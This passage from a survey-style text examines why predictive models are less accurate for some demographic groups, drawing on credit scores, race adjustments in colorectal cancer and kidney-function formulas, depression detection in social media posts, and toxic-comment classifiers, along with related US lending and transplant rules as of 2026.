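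| XGBoost | Groups weighted equally | .840 | .046 | .812 | .076 |

Neither remedy made a meaningful difference. The AUC ignores errors in the overall level of predictions, as the prison data showed for black women. The average squared error includes those errors, but it hardly changed either. For minority applicants, it went from .142 to .140 with separate logistic regressions and from .124 to .125 with separate XGBoost models.

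XGBoost's ability to infer group membership from the other features does not seem to explain why separate fitting didn't help. Logistic regression was worse at guessing who belonged to a minority (an AUC of .66 against .73), so under that explanation it should have gained more from separate fitting, and it didn't. Small samples did not hide a benefit either. Cutting the non-minority training data to the size of the minority data lowered XGBoost's AUC for non-minority applicants only from .887 to .884. The separate models also relied on similar features in similar ways.

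The most likely explanation is that a given credit report has much the same relation to default in each group, but disadvantaged applicants more often have reports that predict default poorly. This is close to covariate shift, where one pooled rule is best for everyone. P(Y | X, A) is nearly equal to P(Y | X) when X is the whole report, even though the two differ when X is only the VantageScore. If a score made full use of the reports, applicants with the same score would default at nearly the same rate in each group. VantageScore's unequal slopes therefore suggest that it doesn't discount the less reliable reports enough. Correcting this would make the predicted default rates more accurate but would not supply the information missing from those reports.

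### Which reports predict poorly

VantageScore's AUC was .72 for people with one or two accounts and .85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Past defaults also made scores less accurate. The AUC was .82 for people without a default on file and .72 for people who had once been at least 90 days late.

Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' credit files into nine types by length, past defaults and whether the file included a mortgage. They estimate that differences between groups in the mix of file types account for 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants. These figures are approximate because a group's AUC is not simply an average of the AUCs for its parts.

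In these data, a short history reduced the credit score's accuracy most when the applicant had also defaulted. Blattner and Nelson counted a file as thin if it had fewer than nine accounts or less than ten years of history. Among non-minority applicants with no past default, the AUC was .83 for thin files and .82 for longer files that included a mortgage. Among non-minority applicants with a serious default, it was .69 for thin files and .76 for longer files with a mortgage. About 24% of minority applicants had both a thin file and a serious default, compared with 11% of non-minority applicants.

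The rest of the gap came mainly from people with no default on file. Among those with thin files, the AUC was .83 for non-minority applicants and .75 for minority applicants, so a first default was harder to predict for minority applicants. Some of their earlier defaults may be missing from the data, because lenders such as payday lenders often don't report to the main credit bureaus. Or first defaults may be inherently less predictable for people with less stable incomes. Earlier research found that the earnings of minority and low-income workers are more exposed to recessions. If unstable income is the reason, a longer record of past borrowing would not close the whole gap.

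### What the noise costs applicants

Blattner and Nelson estimated the effect on approvals by modelling a lender who knows each applicant's credit score and has other information, such as existing debts and the value of the home. They estimated how much information lenders have by comparing the default rates of average borrowers and those who only just qualified. The more lenders know, the larger this difference should be.

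Regulators periodically check whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks approve more loans there shortly before these checks. The additional loans made it possible to study borrowers who only just qualified. They defaulted at a rate of 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for non-minority borrowers, compared with averages of 5.5% and 4.2%.

In the fitted model, the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as that for other applicants. If minority applicants' scores were equally precise, the model predicts that their approval rate would rise from 37.4% to 45.4%, closing almost half of the gap with the 54.5% rate for non-minority applicants. A lender who can't rely on a score has to use the average for similar applicants instead. When that average is too low for approval, good applicants have no way to distinguish themselves.

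Low-income applicants would gain only 0.8 percentage points. By the model's estimates, their scores are only about 1.2 times as noisy as those of higher-income applicants, but their true risk varies much less. People with similar risks are harder to rank even with good data, so the low AUC for low-income applicants is weaker evidence of noisy scores than it first appears. The estimates for this group are also less certain, because the exams had a statistically weaker effect on lending to them.

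These simulations assume perfect competition between lenders and leave the groups' true risks unchanged. They also omit a longer-term effect that Blattner and Nelson consider important. People who can't get loans don't build the repayment records that would make their future scores more accurate.

### Coin flips and equal approval rates

*Differential Validity in Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2025; published in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* in 2026) argues that lending law should consider how accurately lenders identify creditworthy people in each group. Regulators and courts have focused almost entirely on whether groups receive loans at similar rates and prices.

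They illustrate the problem with a lender who uses highly accurate scores for one group and flips coins for another. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 50 would repay. In the first group, the lender approves exactly those 50. In the second, the lender approves 25 people who would repay and 25 who would default. The approval rate is 50% in both groups, but in the second, half of the applicants who would repay are denied a loan, and half of those who get one can't repay it.

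Market pressure may not solve this, because a lender loses money on a bad loan but does not bear the full social cost of rejecting someone who would have repaid. Caro and colleagues add that an accurate model for a minority group may cost more to build and earn less.

They define validity broadly, as the correlation between lending decisions and successful loans, but mostly measure it by the approval rate among applicants who would repay. In the example, this rate is 100% for the first group and 50% for the second. Computer scientists call equality on this measure "equality of opportunity".

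The measure describes a lender's decisions, so, like other error rates, it can differ between groups even when the features have the same relation to the outcome, and it can be equal when that relation differs. Suppose half of the first group have high scores, and 90% of high scorers and 30% of low scorers would repay. In the second group, 60% have high scores, and 75% of high scorers and 37.5% of low scorers would repay. If the lender approves everyone with a high score, it approves 75% of those who would repay in each group, even though 10% of high scorers in the first group would default, compared with 25% in the second.

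Caro and colleagues acknowledge that equal validity can conflict with equal approval rates. If 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay and 60 of 100 in another, a lender with perfect information would approve those 80 and those 60. To approve 70 in each group, it would have to reject ten people in the first group who would repay and approve ten in the second who would default. They leave how to balance the two goals to future work.

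Their measure also requires knowing how many rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants, and 54 of them repay. If 10 of the 40 rejected applicants would have repaid, the lender approved 84% of the good applicants. If 30 would have, it approved only 64%. The lender can't tell from its own records which case it is in. Rejected applicants' payments on other loans offer some evidence, but a person who keeps up with a credit card might have struggled with a mortgage payment on top of it. Loans that banks make before exams provide evidence only about people close to the cutoff.

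### US lending rules in late 2026

Caro and colleagues base their argument on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral policy can be illegal if it harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. A person who sues must first show a disparity. The lender can then defend the policy by showing that it serves a business need, such as predicting repayment, but still loses if a less discriminatory policy would meet that need. Caro and colleagues want unequal validity to count as a disparity. They point out that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 was meant to make credit "equally available to all credit-worthy customers".

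Federal agencies have since largely abandoned the disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025 an executive order told them to give such cases low priority. A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. In August the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

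Courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the law. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued over the rule on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second suit against the rule. The rule also doesn't change the Fair Housing Act. That act covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims.

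Some states are moving in the opposite direction. New Jersey's disparate-impact rule took effect in late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

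The CFPB's rule leaves in place the federal ban on treating applicants differently by race, so lenders still can't use a separate scoring model for each racial group. Judging by Blattner and Nelson's refitted models, this ban makes scores only slightly less accurate for minority applicants.

### Can other data narrow the gap?

Lenders could use "alternative data" from outside the standard credit report, such as rent and utility payments, payday loans, or cash flow (the income and spending in a bank account). Caro and colleagues warn that fear of disparate-impact claims may discourage lenders from using new data that would improve predictions but widen the gap in approval rates.

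Evidence is mixed on whether such data would narrow the accuracy gap. When Blattner and Nelson added payday-loan records to their models, the gap did not shrink. Earlier research suggests this may be because people who use payday loans also tend to be behind on ordinary debts, so their standard credit reports already show signs of trouble. Caro and colleagues cite more encouraging results from *Invisible Primes*, a 2022 study of a financial technology lender, which found that new data can identify good borrowers among people with poor credit scores. But this finding doesn't show that the accuracy gap between demographic groups narrows.

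Information beyond the credit score seems to help disadvantaged applicants more. When Blattner and Nelson limited their simulated lender to the credit score alone, the rate of wrongful rejections rose from 9.7% to 14.0% for minority applicants, but only from 3.2% to 3.9% for non-minority applicants. For low-income applicants, it rose from 6.2% to 12.6%.

More data can also improve predictions for everyone but leave the gap nearly unchanged. Replacing the 35-feature logistic regression with a 219-feature XGBoost model raised the AUC by .054 for minority applicants and .052 for non-minority applicants. To narrow the gap, cash-flow data would have to improve predictions more for people with uninformative credit reports than for everyone else. This is plausible for first defaults, since a bank account can show falling income before the owner misses a payment. Blattner and Nelson had no bank-account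 records to test this.

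## Family history and race in predicting colorectal cancer

People whose parents or siblings have had colorectal cancer are more likely to develop it, so doctors often screen them earlier or more frequently. A risk model can also use family history, alongside features such as age and smoking, but the feature's usefulness depends on what patients know and what clinics record. A medical record with no family history looks the same whether the patient's relatives were healthy or nobody asked. A pooled model therefore can't discount the missing information as it can with a thin credit file, where the lack of data is visible.

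Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, argue that differences in how completely family history is recorded can be a reason to give a model the patient's race. If records miss more family histories for black patients, the absence of a recorded history is weaker evidence of low risk for them, and a model without race can't account for that.

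### How complete the records are

Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients at two US health systems. The University of Utah system's records had some information about cancer in the family for 42.8% of white patients and 17.3% of black patients. The figures at NYU Langone in New York were 33.8% and 24.4%. The New York records also differed by language, with this information available for 31.1% of English speakers and 15.1% of Spanish speakers.

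Black patients having fewer relatives with cancer could explain part of the racial gap. But the Utah records were also less likely to contain any family history for black patients (54.3%) than for white patients (70.8%).

Patients may not know what illness a relative had, and doctors may not ask. Relatives may also have had less medical care. *Racial differences in a high-risk colorectal cancer referral population* found that fewer relatives of African American patients than of white patients came to one cancer risk clinic, and that fewer African Americans had genetic tests there, although the two groups had similar clinical characteristics.

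### What a missed history does to the slope

Suppose a group has 10,000 people, and 1,000 of them have a parent or sibling who had colorectal cancer. Within ten years, 3% of those 1,000 and 1.5% of everyone else develop the disease. The table shows what a researcher would see if the records were complete, if they missed half of the true histories, and if they also listed a false history for 500 people.

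| Records | Cancer rate, recorded history | Cancer rate, no recorded history | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.00% | 1.50% | 2.00 |
| Half of true histories missed | 3.00% | 1.58% | 1.90 |
| Half missed, 500 false ones added | 2.25% | 1.58% | 1.42 |

Missed histories flatten the slope because they put high-risk people in the "no history" group and raise its cancer rate. The effect is small because 500 extra people change the rate little in a group of 9,500. Even if the records missed nearly every history, the ratio would fall only to 1.82. False histories flatten the slope more because they add lower-risk people to the much smaller group with a recorded history. Hempenius, Groenwold and colleagues (2021), in *Drug exposure misclassification in pharmacoepidemiology*, found the same asymmetry when they simulated errors in records of who had taken a drug.

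Missing family histories reduce the feature's usefulness more than they reduce its slope. With complete records, family history identifies 30 of the 165 people who will develop cancer. If half of the histories are missing, it identifies 15.

### The Southern cohort

Zink and colleagues used the Southern Community Cohort Study, which enrolled people between 2002 and 2009, mostly at community health centres in twelve southeastern states. Their sample was 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 who had never had colorectal cancer, 69.1% of them black. The survey asked everyone about cancer in their parents, full brothers and full sisters, so gaps in these data should mostly be due to people not knowing their family history, rather than doctors not asking about it.

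Black participants reported a family history of colorectal cancer less often than white participants (5.9% against 8.4%), and more of them didn't know whether a relative had had cancer (7.2% against 4.4%). Yet black participants developed colorectal cancer more often within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%), even though white participants were older on average. A group with more cancer should usually have more affected relatives, so the lower reported rate suggests that black participants' histories were less complete.

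The researchers then fitted a separate model for each group, with age and family history as features. They counted "don't know" answers about family history as "no". Among white participants, a reported history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.38). Among black participants, it multiplied them by 0.98 (0.72 to 1.29), so it had no detectable predictive value. Because the outcome is so rare, these odds ratios are almost the same as ratios of rates.

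### Shifting the baseline and changing the weight

As in the regression used for the GATB, a risk formula can include race as a main effect, which shifts the baseline for every black patient, or as an interaction, which changes the weight of a feature such as family history.

Zink and colleagues compared a race-blind model with one that included race and its interaction with family history. Both models also included the features of a National Institutes of Health risk tool, such as past colonoscopies, weight, smoking and diet. In the race-blind model, a reported family history multiplied everyone's odds of colorectal cancer by 1.26. In the race-adjusted model, it multiplied the odds by 1.80 for white participants and 1.02 for black participants. Among people without a reported family history, black participants had 1.38 times the odds of white participants.

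The next table compares people who are alike on every other feature. Odds are relative to a white person with no reported history in the race-adjusted model. The race-blind column is approximate. The middle column shows a hypothetical model that keeps the weight of 1.26 for everyone and shifts only the baseline.

| Person | Race-blind | Baseline shift only | Baseline and weight |
|---|---|---|---|
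| White, no reported history | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| White, reported history | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no reported history | 1.26 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Black, reported history | 1.59 | 1.73 | 1.40 |

For black people who report a family history, using race to shift the baseline raises their estimated risk, but also using it to change the weight given to family history brings the estimate below the race-blind one. Critics of race adjustment worry that it will move black patients into lower risk categories, and this model probably does lower the estimate for the 5.9% of black participants with a reported history. A doctor should not delay screening because of that lower estimate. *Family history of prostate and colorectal cancer and risk of colorectal cancer* (Beebe-Dimmer, Yee and colleagues, 2017) describes the American Cancer Society's advice to start colonoscopies by age 40 for many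 people with an affected relative, and that advice makes no exception by race.

Adjusting for race raises the estimate for all other black people. When Zink and colleagues flagged the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, 66.1% of those flagged were black under the race-blind model and 74.4% under the race-adjusted model. Black participants accounted for about 72% of the cancers, so the race-blind model flagged too few of them and the adjusted model slightly more than their share. Adjustment also raised the black share when the researchers flagged only the top quarter, tenth or hundredth.

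Neither model ranks people well, and ranking hardly improved. The AUC rose from .606 to .613 overall (p = .057), from .608 to .611 for black participants, and from .612 to .613 for white participants. A baseline shift can't change the order of people within one group, so the gain among black participants must come from the new weight on family history and small changes in the other weights. Calibration improved more clearly, since the race-blind model had underpredicted risk for black participants and overpredicted it for white participants.

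### How much do missing histories explain?

Two of the study's findings seem to have different causes. Most of the change in who gets flagged comes from the baseline shift, because few people report a family history. Missed histories can raise the baseline, but not by much. In the example above, missing half the histories raised the cancer rate among people without a recorded history by 5%, and missing all of them would have raised it by 10%, whereas the black participants' odds were 38% higher. Zink and colleagues attribute the higher baseline to several causes, including less screening, poorer access to care and environmental factors. A model could therefore need the baseline shift even if every family history were complete.

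The difference in weight fits their explanation better, but missed family histories alone would not produce a difference this large either. Suppose a true family history multiplies the risk by 1.74 in both groups and a tenth of black participants have one. If the survey missed histories at random and recorded no false ones, the measured ratio would still be at least about 1.6. For it to fall to 1.29, the top of the confidence interval for black participants, more than half of the histories they reported would have to be false.

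Chance may account for some of the rest. The true ratio for white participants could be well below 1.74, although the interaction was statistically significant (p = .010). Family histories may also not be missing at random. A relative's cancer signals more risk if the relative was young at diagnosis, but the models included only whether there was a history. If black participants knew mainly about relatives who fell ill late in life, the histories they reported would predict cancer less well.

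Zink and colleagues found that the difference remained when they accounted for education, income and insurance, when they changed how they identified cancer cases, and when they treated "don't know" as its own category or grouped it with "yes". These checks make it less likely that poverty or the coding of "don't know" explains the result. But the researchers did not compare participants' answers with their relatives' medical records, which would directly test for both missed and false histories.

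Beebe-Dimmer and colleagues saw the opposite pattern in a cohort of 75,999 women from the Women's Health Initiative, a long-running US study of women past menopause. Black women with a family history developed colorectal cancer at 1.80 times the rate of black women without one (1.10 to 2.93). For white women, the ratio was 1.31 (1.11 to 1.55). Only 98 black women developed the disease, 21 of them with a family history, so the researchers did not formally test the difference.

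This result contradicts any general claim that family history is uninformative for black patients. It is consistent with the explanation based on data quality, and may support it. The researchers left out women whose family history was missing, and among women who stayed free of the disease, the share reporting an affected relative was nearly equal, at 13.9% of black women and 15.2% of white women. Family history may predict cancer in both groups when both know it about equally well. With so few cases, though, the two cohorts could also differ by chance.

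### Removing race from kidney equations

Doctors can't easily measure how well kidneys filter blood, so they estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The estimate is called eGFR, for estimated glomerular filtration rate, and a lower value means worse kidney function. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, write that a 1999 equation raised the estimate by 21% for every black patient. Its developers justified this by saying black people have more muscle on average, which Obayemi and colleagues call a misconception. A 2009 equation reduced the increase to 16%.

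This is a pure baseline shift, because it multiplies the result without changing the weight of creatinine. The consequences were greatest near an eGFR of 20, the level below which doctors generally refer patients for a transplant. With the 16% increase, a black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 had a reported eGFR of 20.9. The reported eGFR did not fall to 20 until the unadjusted estimate fell to 17.2. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for the US waiting list. Its *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race inclusive eGFR calculations* explains that some black candidates started gaining waiting time later because of the increase. Waiting time is a major factor in who receives a kidney.

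In 2021, a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended an equation that does not use race. OPTN made race-free estimates mandatory in July 2022, and from January 2023 it required transplant centres to restore the waiting time that black candidates had lost.

Nationally, 21,119 candidates regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time between January 2023 and June 2025, according to a March 2026 study by Khazanchi and colleagues, which HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* summarises. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among black candidates. But ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates* reports that newer data show the gains stalling, because many patients still have trouble getting onto the list.

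Incomplete records also limited the remedy. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues found that only 109 of 274 potentially eligible black patients regained time. They gained 2.7 years on average, and one gained 21. For 104 of the others, the centre could not find the old laboratory results it needed.

These studies show that the race term delayed transplants. They don't show that the new equation estimates kidney function more accurately for black patients, because restoring waiting time would move people up the list even if the equation were no more accurate. Accuracy matters because doctors also use eGFR to choose drug doses. A lower eGFR brings a transplant closer, but it can also mean a smaller dose of chemotherapy or exclusion from a trial.

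*Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation by Casal and colleagues with 340 black patients from early cancer drug trials. Removing the race term from the 2009 equation increased the number who would be ineligible for a drug or need an adjusted dose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. Whether this would harm the patients depends on which estimate is closer to their true kidney function. If the lower one is, the race term had been exposing some of them to overdoses. The simulation only removed a term from the 2009 equation, so it does not directly measure the effect of the 2021 equation that replaced it.

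### Arguments over race as an input

The most basic objection to using race is that it is a crude category. Zink and colleagues counted anyone who ticked "Black/African-American" as black, even if they also ticked another group, but counted people as white only if they ticked nothing else. Kidney function formulas for different countries have the same problem. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* notes that the black participants in the main US kidney research were African Americans, while a European consortium recruited black participants in France, Ivory Coast and Congo. There is little reason to expect one race multiplier to suit all of them.

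Critics also worry that a race term treats a social disparity as a fixed fact about patients. If black patients have more colorectal cancer partly because they get less screening, a formula fitted today will keep predicting the higher rate after screening improves, until someone refits it. The weight on family history can become outdated in the same way. If a clinic started taking careful histories from everyone, the old model would still give almost no weight to a black patient's history, so its predictions would be wrong for the patients whose records had improved.

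The argument for fixing the records is that refitting the model can't supply information they lack, as with uninformative credit reports. In the example with 10,000 people, no reweighting would find the 15 future cancer patients whose family histories are missing, but asking patients about their family history might.

The kidney equations provide some evidence that better measurement reduces the need to adjust for race. The 2012 equation, which combines creatinine with cystatin C, a second substance in the blood, raises the estimate for black patients by 8%, half the increase with creatinine alone. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) proposes a systematic version of this approach, in which researchers find measurable individual traits that account for the differences between groups, fit models without the demographic variable, and test them against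 the adjusted formula on new populations. Its test case is lung function, with data on nearly 160,000 people.

Defenders of race adjustment reply that patients need decisions before the records improve. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) describes the concern that leaving race out could make predictions worse for everyone and particularly disadvantage minority patients. Pierson said more bluntly, in a news release that Technion Canada republished as *Considering Race In Colon Cancer Prediction Reduces Disparities*, that without race the algorithm has to treat family history as equally useful for everyone, even though it is not.

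Zink and colleagues argue that unequal care leaves unequal records, not that race is biological. In the 2023 version of their paper, *Race Corrections in Clinical Algorithms Can Help Correct for Racial Disparities*, they recommend better data collection "in addition to, or in place of" race correction. They also acknowledge that they did not test whether flagging more black patients would lead to more screening.

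The kidney and cancer cases are easier to reconcile than the general debate suggests. The race term in the kidney formula made black patients look healthier and delayed their access to a scarce treatment, while the one in the cancer model makes most of them look sicker and would move them towards screening. Neither result settles whether formulas in general should include race, but a developer who removes it from a colorectal cancer model because of the kidney example would probably flag fewer black patients.

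### Professional bodies and regulators

Medical organisations have mostly moved towards removing race from clinical tools. KDIGO's international kidney guidelines recommend against using race to estimate kidney function, and KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have abandoned race-based tools.

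US transplant policy prohibits centres from using a race-based eGFR. In June 2025, OPTN's Minority Affairs Committee submitted a proposal to the network's board for ongoing monitoring of the waiting-time requirements. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) sets out the proposal.

Federal civil rights rules have been less specific about other clinical tools. A 2024 regulation under the Affordable Care Act required hospitals and other recipients of federal health funding to begin making reasonable efforts by May 2025 to identify tools that use race and reduce any risk of discrimination from them. It did not ban race as an input, so a model like the one by Zink and colleagues could still be allowed, although a lender could not legally build a similar model for credit.

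## Text classifiers for depression and toxic comments

Text classifiers predict a label from written or spoken words. Researchers have trained them to look for signs of depression in social media posts, and websites use them to find toxic comments. The features may be counts of particular words or the numbers a language model uses to represent a passage. In both tasks, the same words can mean different things for different groups. The depression studies compare groups of people who wrote or spoke the words, while Gupta and colleagues, who study toxic comments, compare groups of people the comments are about.

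### Depression in Facebook posts

People with depression tend to use "I", "me" and "my" more often than other people, which psychologists interpret as a sign of self-focus. The link is weak but well replicated. *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection* cites a meta-analysis suggesting that it holds equally across ages, genders and kinds of text.

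Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, tested whether it also holds across race. They recruited American Facebook users who shared their status updates and completed the PHQ-9, a nine-question survey of depressive symptoms. Of the 868 people in the sample, half were black and half were white, and the researchers matched the two groups on age and gender. Women made up 76% of the sample.

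Among white participants, those with more severe depression used "I" words more often. Black participants used these words more than white participants on average, but equally often whether or not they were depressed. Their use of "I" words varied about as much as white participants' use did, so a lack of variation does not explain why it was unrelated to depression.

The researchers also used software to group words that tend to occur together into topics. Across the whole sample, 23 topics expressing negative emotion were related to depression. For five of them, including despair, self-criticism and worthlessness, the relation differed significantly by race and appeared only among white participants. The other 18 showed no significant racial difference, but a test with 434 people in each group will often miss a difference in correlation smaller than about .2.

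### Training on black participants alone

Rai and colleagues then trained models to predict PHQ-9 scores. They trained one model on white participants only and another on black participants only, with similar amounts of text, and tested both on people left out of training. One pair used words, short phrases, word categories and topics, and another pair used BERT, a language model that turns a passage into numbers. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

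| Features | Trained on | White test group | Black test group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and topics | White participants | .392 | .132 |
| Words and topics | Black participants | .204 | .126 |
| BERT | White participants | .347 | .104 |
| BERT | Black participants | .161 | .058 |

Training only on black participants did not improve predictions for them. With words and topics, the correlation stayed at .13, and with BERT it fell to .058, which is not significantly different from zero. If the models predicted black people's scores poorly only because most of the training data came from white people, a model trained entirely on black participants should have predicted their scores about as well as the white model predicted white participants' scores. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the gap between .39 and .13 is about four standard errors.

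Separate models did not help minority applicants in the credit data either. The closest parallel is the "red rash" question that De-Arteaga and colleagues describe, because in both cases the features carry less information about one group. If depression had affected black participants' language just as strongly but in a different way, a model trained only on those participants should have detected it.

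Equal sample sizes rule out imbalance as an explanation, but not a shortage of data in both groups. A model that draws on thousands of possible words and phrases needs many examples to learn a weak relation, and 434 people may be too few. The model trained on black participants did learn some predictive patterns, since its predictions correlated .20 with white participants' scores. A much larger sample of black participants might reveal markers that this one could not.

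Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in black people's language, or may show in features they did not measure, such as tone of voice or speaking rate. For "I" words, they point to research on differences in how black and white Americans think of the self. They also cite evidence that depressed people hold back negative emotions in communities that stigmatise mental illness. If so, the difference may lie in what people are willing to post where friends and relatives can read it.

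The result matters for public health as well as for individual patients. Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people’s Facebook posts* describes programs that scan posts for a rise in depression across a population. A program that relied on these markers could miss a rise among Black residents.

### The questionnaire as a label

The comparison assumes that the PHQ-9 measures depression equally well in both groups. If black participants' answers contained more random error, any model's predictions would correlate less with those answers, even if their posts revealed depression just as clearly.

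Random error in a label multiplies the correlation by the square root of the label's reliability. For random error alone to lower the correlation from .39 to .13, the PHQ-9 would have to be only about a ninth as reliable for black participants as for white participants. If its reliability were .9 for white participants, it would be .1 for black participants, which would make the questionnaire almost worthless for them. Random error can therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

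Systematic error is harder to rule out. If participants all understated their depression by the same amount, the correlation would not change, as with supervisors' ratings. But if some severely depressed participants reported few symptoms on the questionnaire and wrote openly about their distress on Facebook, a model that recognised their depression would be marked wrong. Refitting the model to the same answers would not reveal this, so researchers would need another measure of depression, such as a clinical interview.

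Case severity also affects how well a model appears to work. Rutowski, Shriberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models*, tested a depression model on older people who repeated a shorter version of the questionnaire about once a week. The AUC was .82 for people who always scored on the same side of the depression cutoff and .61 for people who crossed it. Many of those who crossed it were probably borderline cases, and a group with more such cases will be harder to classify.

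### Speech and other languages

The same company study, by researchers at Ellipsis Health, found much smaller differences by race. People answered an app's questions aloud, on topics such as their home life and concerns, using about 800 words per session. The model's AUC was .829 for 2,047 white speakers, .815 for 244 black speakers and .788 for 246 Hispanic speakers. If predictions and symptoms are normally distributed, Rai and colleagues' correlations of .39 and .13 correspond to AUCs of about .69 and .56 for identifying the most depressed quarter of each group.

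These results make it unlikely that black Americans' language generally fails to reveal depression. The app asked everybody about their lives, whereas Facebook users choose what to disclose. Ellipsis Health also had thousands of sessions to train its model on. However, at a cutoff intended to balance false positives and false negatives, the model wrongly flagged 38% of black speakers without depression and 25% of white ones.

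Markers of depression may also not apply across languages. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* (2023) found that first-person singular pronouns were not important in its model. One reason may be that depressed users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, often leave out the subject of a sentence.

### Toxic comments about men and women

Gupta and colleagues expected toxic comments about men and toxic comments about women to share some features but not others. A phrase such as "I hate" can be aimed at anyone, while some insults are used against only one group. A single model trained on comments about both groups may miss insults used against the smaller group, and separate models cannot learn the common patterns from each other's data.

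Their solution is multi-task learning, in which one network performs several related tasks. A language model called DistilBERT first turns each comment into numbers. A shared layer of 512 units processes these numbers and passes the result to three branches, each with its own layers. One branch estimates whether the comment is toxic at all, another whether it is toxic towards men, and the third whether it is toxic towards women.

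Training such a network usually requires a label for every task. Earlier researchers therefore labelled a comment like "I hate men" as toxic towards men and non-toxic towards women. The women's branch then learns to treat "I hate" as harmless. Gupta and colleagues call this *label contamination*. Their training data had 7,099 toxic comments, including 2,539 that targeted only men and 3,159 that targeted only women. The usual labelling would mark 36% of all toxic comments as non-toxic for the women's branch, and 45% for the men's branch.

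They avoid this by having each branch learn only from comments about its own group. For group k, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

loss_k = the sum over comments i about group k of w_i × [−y_i log p_ik − (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_ik)]

Here y_i is 1 for a toxic comment and 0 otherwise, and p_ik is the branch's estimated probability that the comment is toxic. The term in brackets is large when the branch gives the wrong label a high probability. The weight w_i is about six times as large for toxic comments because they make up about 15% of the data. Training on a comment about women alone updates the women's branch, the general branch and the shared layer, but not the men's branch.

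Gupta and colleagues tested this method on Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments. They trained on 48,588 comments and tested on 22,586. They compared the method with separate models, a network that used the usual labels, and a "cross-stitch" network, whose branches exchange information through learned weights. In the table, recall is the percentage of toxic comments that a model flags, and precision is the percentage of flagged comments that are toxic.

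| Model | Recall, men | Recall, women | Precision, men | Precision, women | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 23.8 | 23.6 | 56.9 | 56.4 | 85.6 | 87.0 |
| Cross-stitch network | 13.3 | 4.6 | 67.0 | 69.1 | 85.8 | 86.6 |
| Shared layer, usual labels | 4.2 | 2.8 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Shared layer, relevant comments only | 28.7 | 31.2 | 55.9 | 53.7 | 85.7 | 86.7 |

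The models differ little in accuracy. Labeling every comment non-toxic would be correct for 84.8% of comments about men and 86.2% of those about women. Recall differs much more. The new method has the highest recall for both groups, but it still misses about 70% of toxic comments.

Some of the new method's advantage over separate models may come from flagging more comments. The recall and precision figures imply that it flagged about 8.0% of comments about women, compared with 5.8% for the separate model. Lowering the separate model's cutoff would also have raised its recall, though with some loss of precision. Gupta and colleagues do not compare the models' AUCs, which would show whether the new method ranks comments better.

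The results are also weak evidence that classifiers need different rules for toxic comments about men and about women. A pooled single-task model caught 25.2% of all toxic comments, slightly more than the separate models caught in either group. In the new network, the general branch caught 29.0%, about the same as the two specialised branches. The largest improvement, from about 3% or 4% to about 30%, came from removing false labels. Other targets, such as religious or ethnic groups, may attract more distinctive abuse than men and women do.

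The method also requires a label for whom each comment is about. Human annotators supplied these labels in the experiment, but a moderation system would have to predict them, and a wrong prediction would send the comment to the wrong branch.

### The cost of splitting the data

Separate models for each group are also called decoupled classifiers. In *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) define the "cost of coupling" as the largest possible gap, over all populations, between the error of the best single model of a given type and that of the best set of separate models of the same type.

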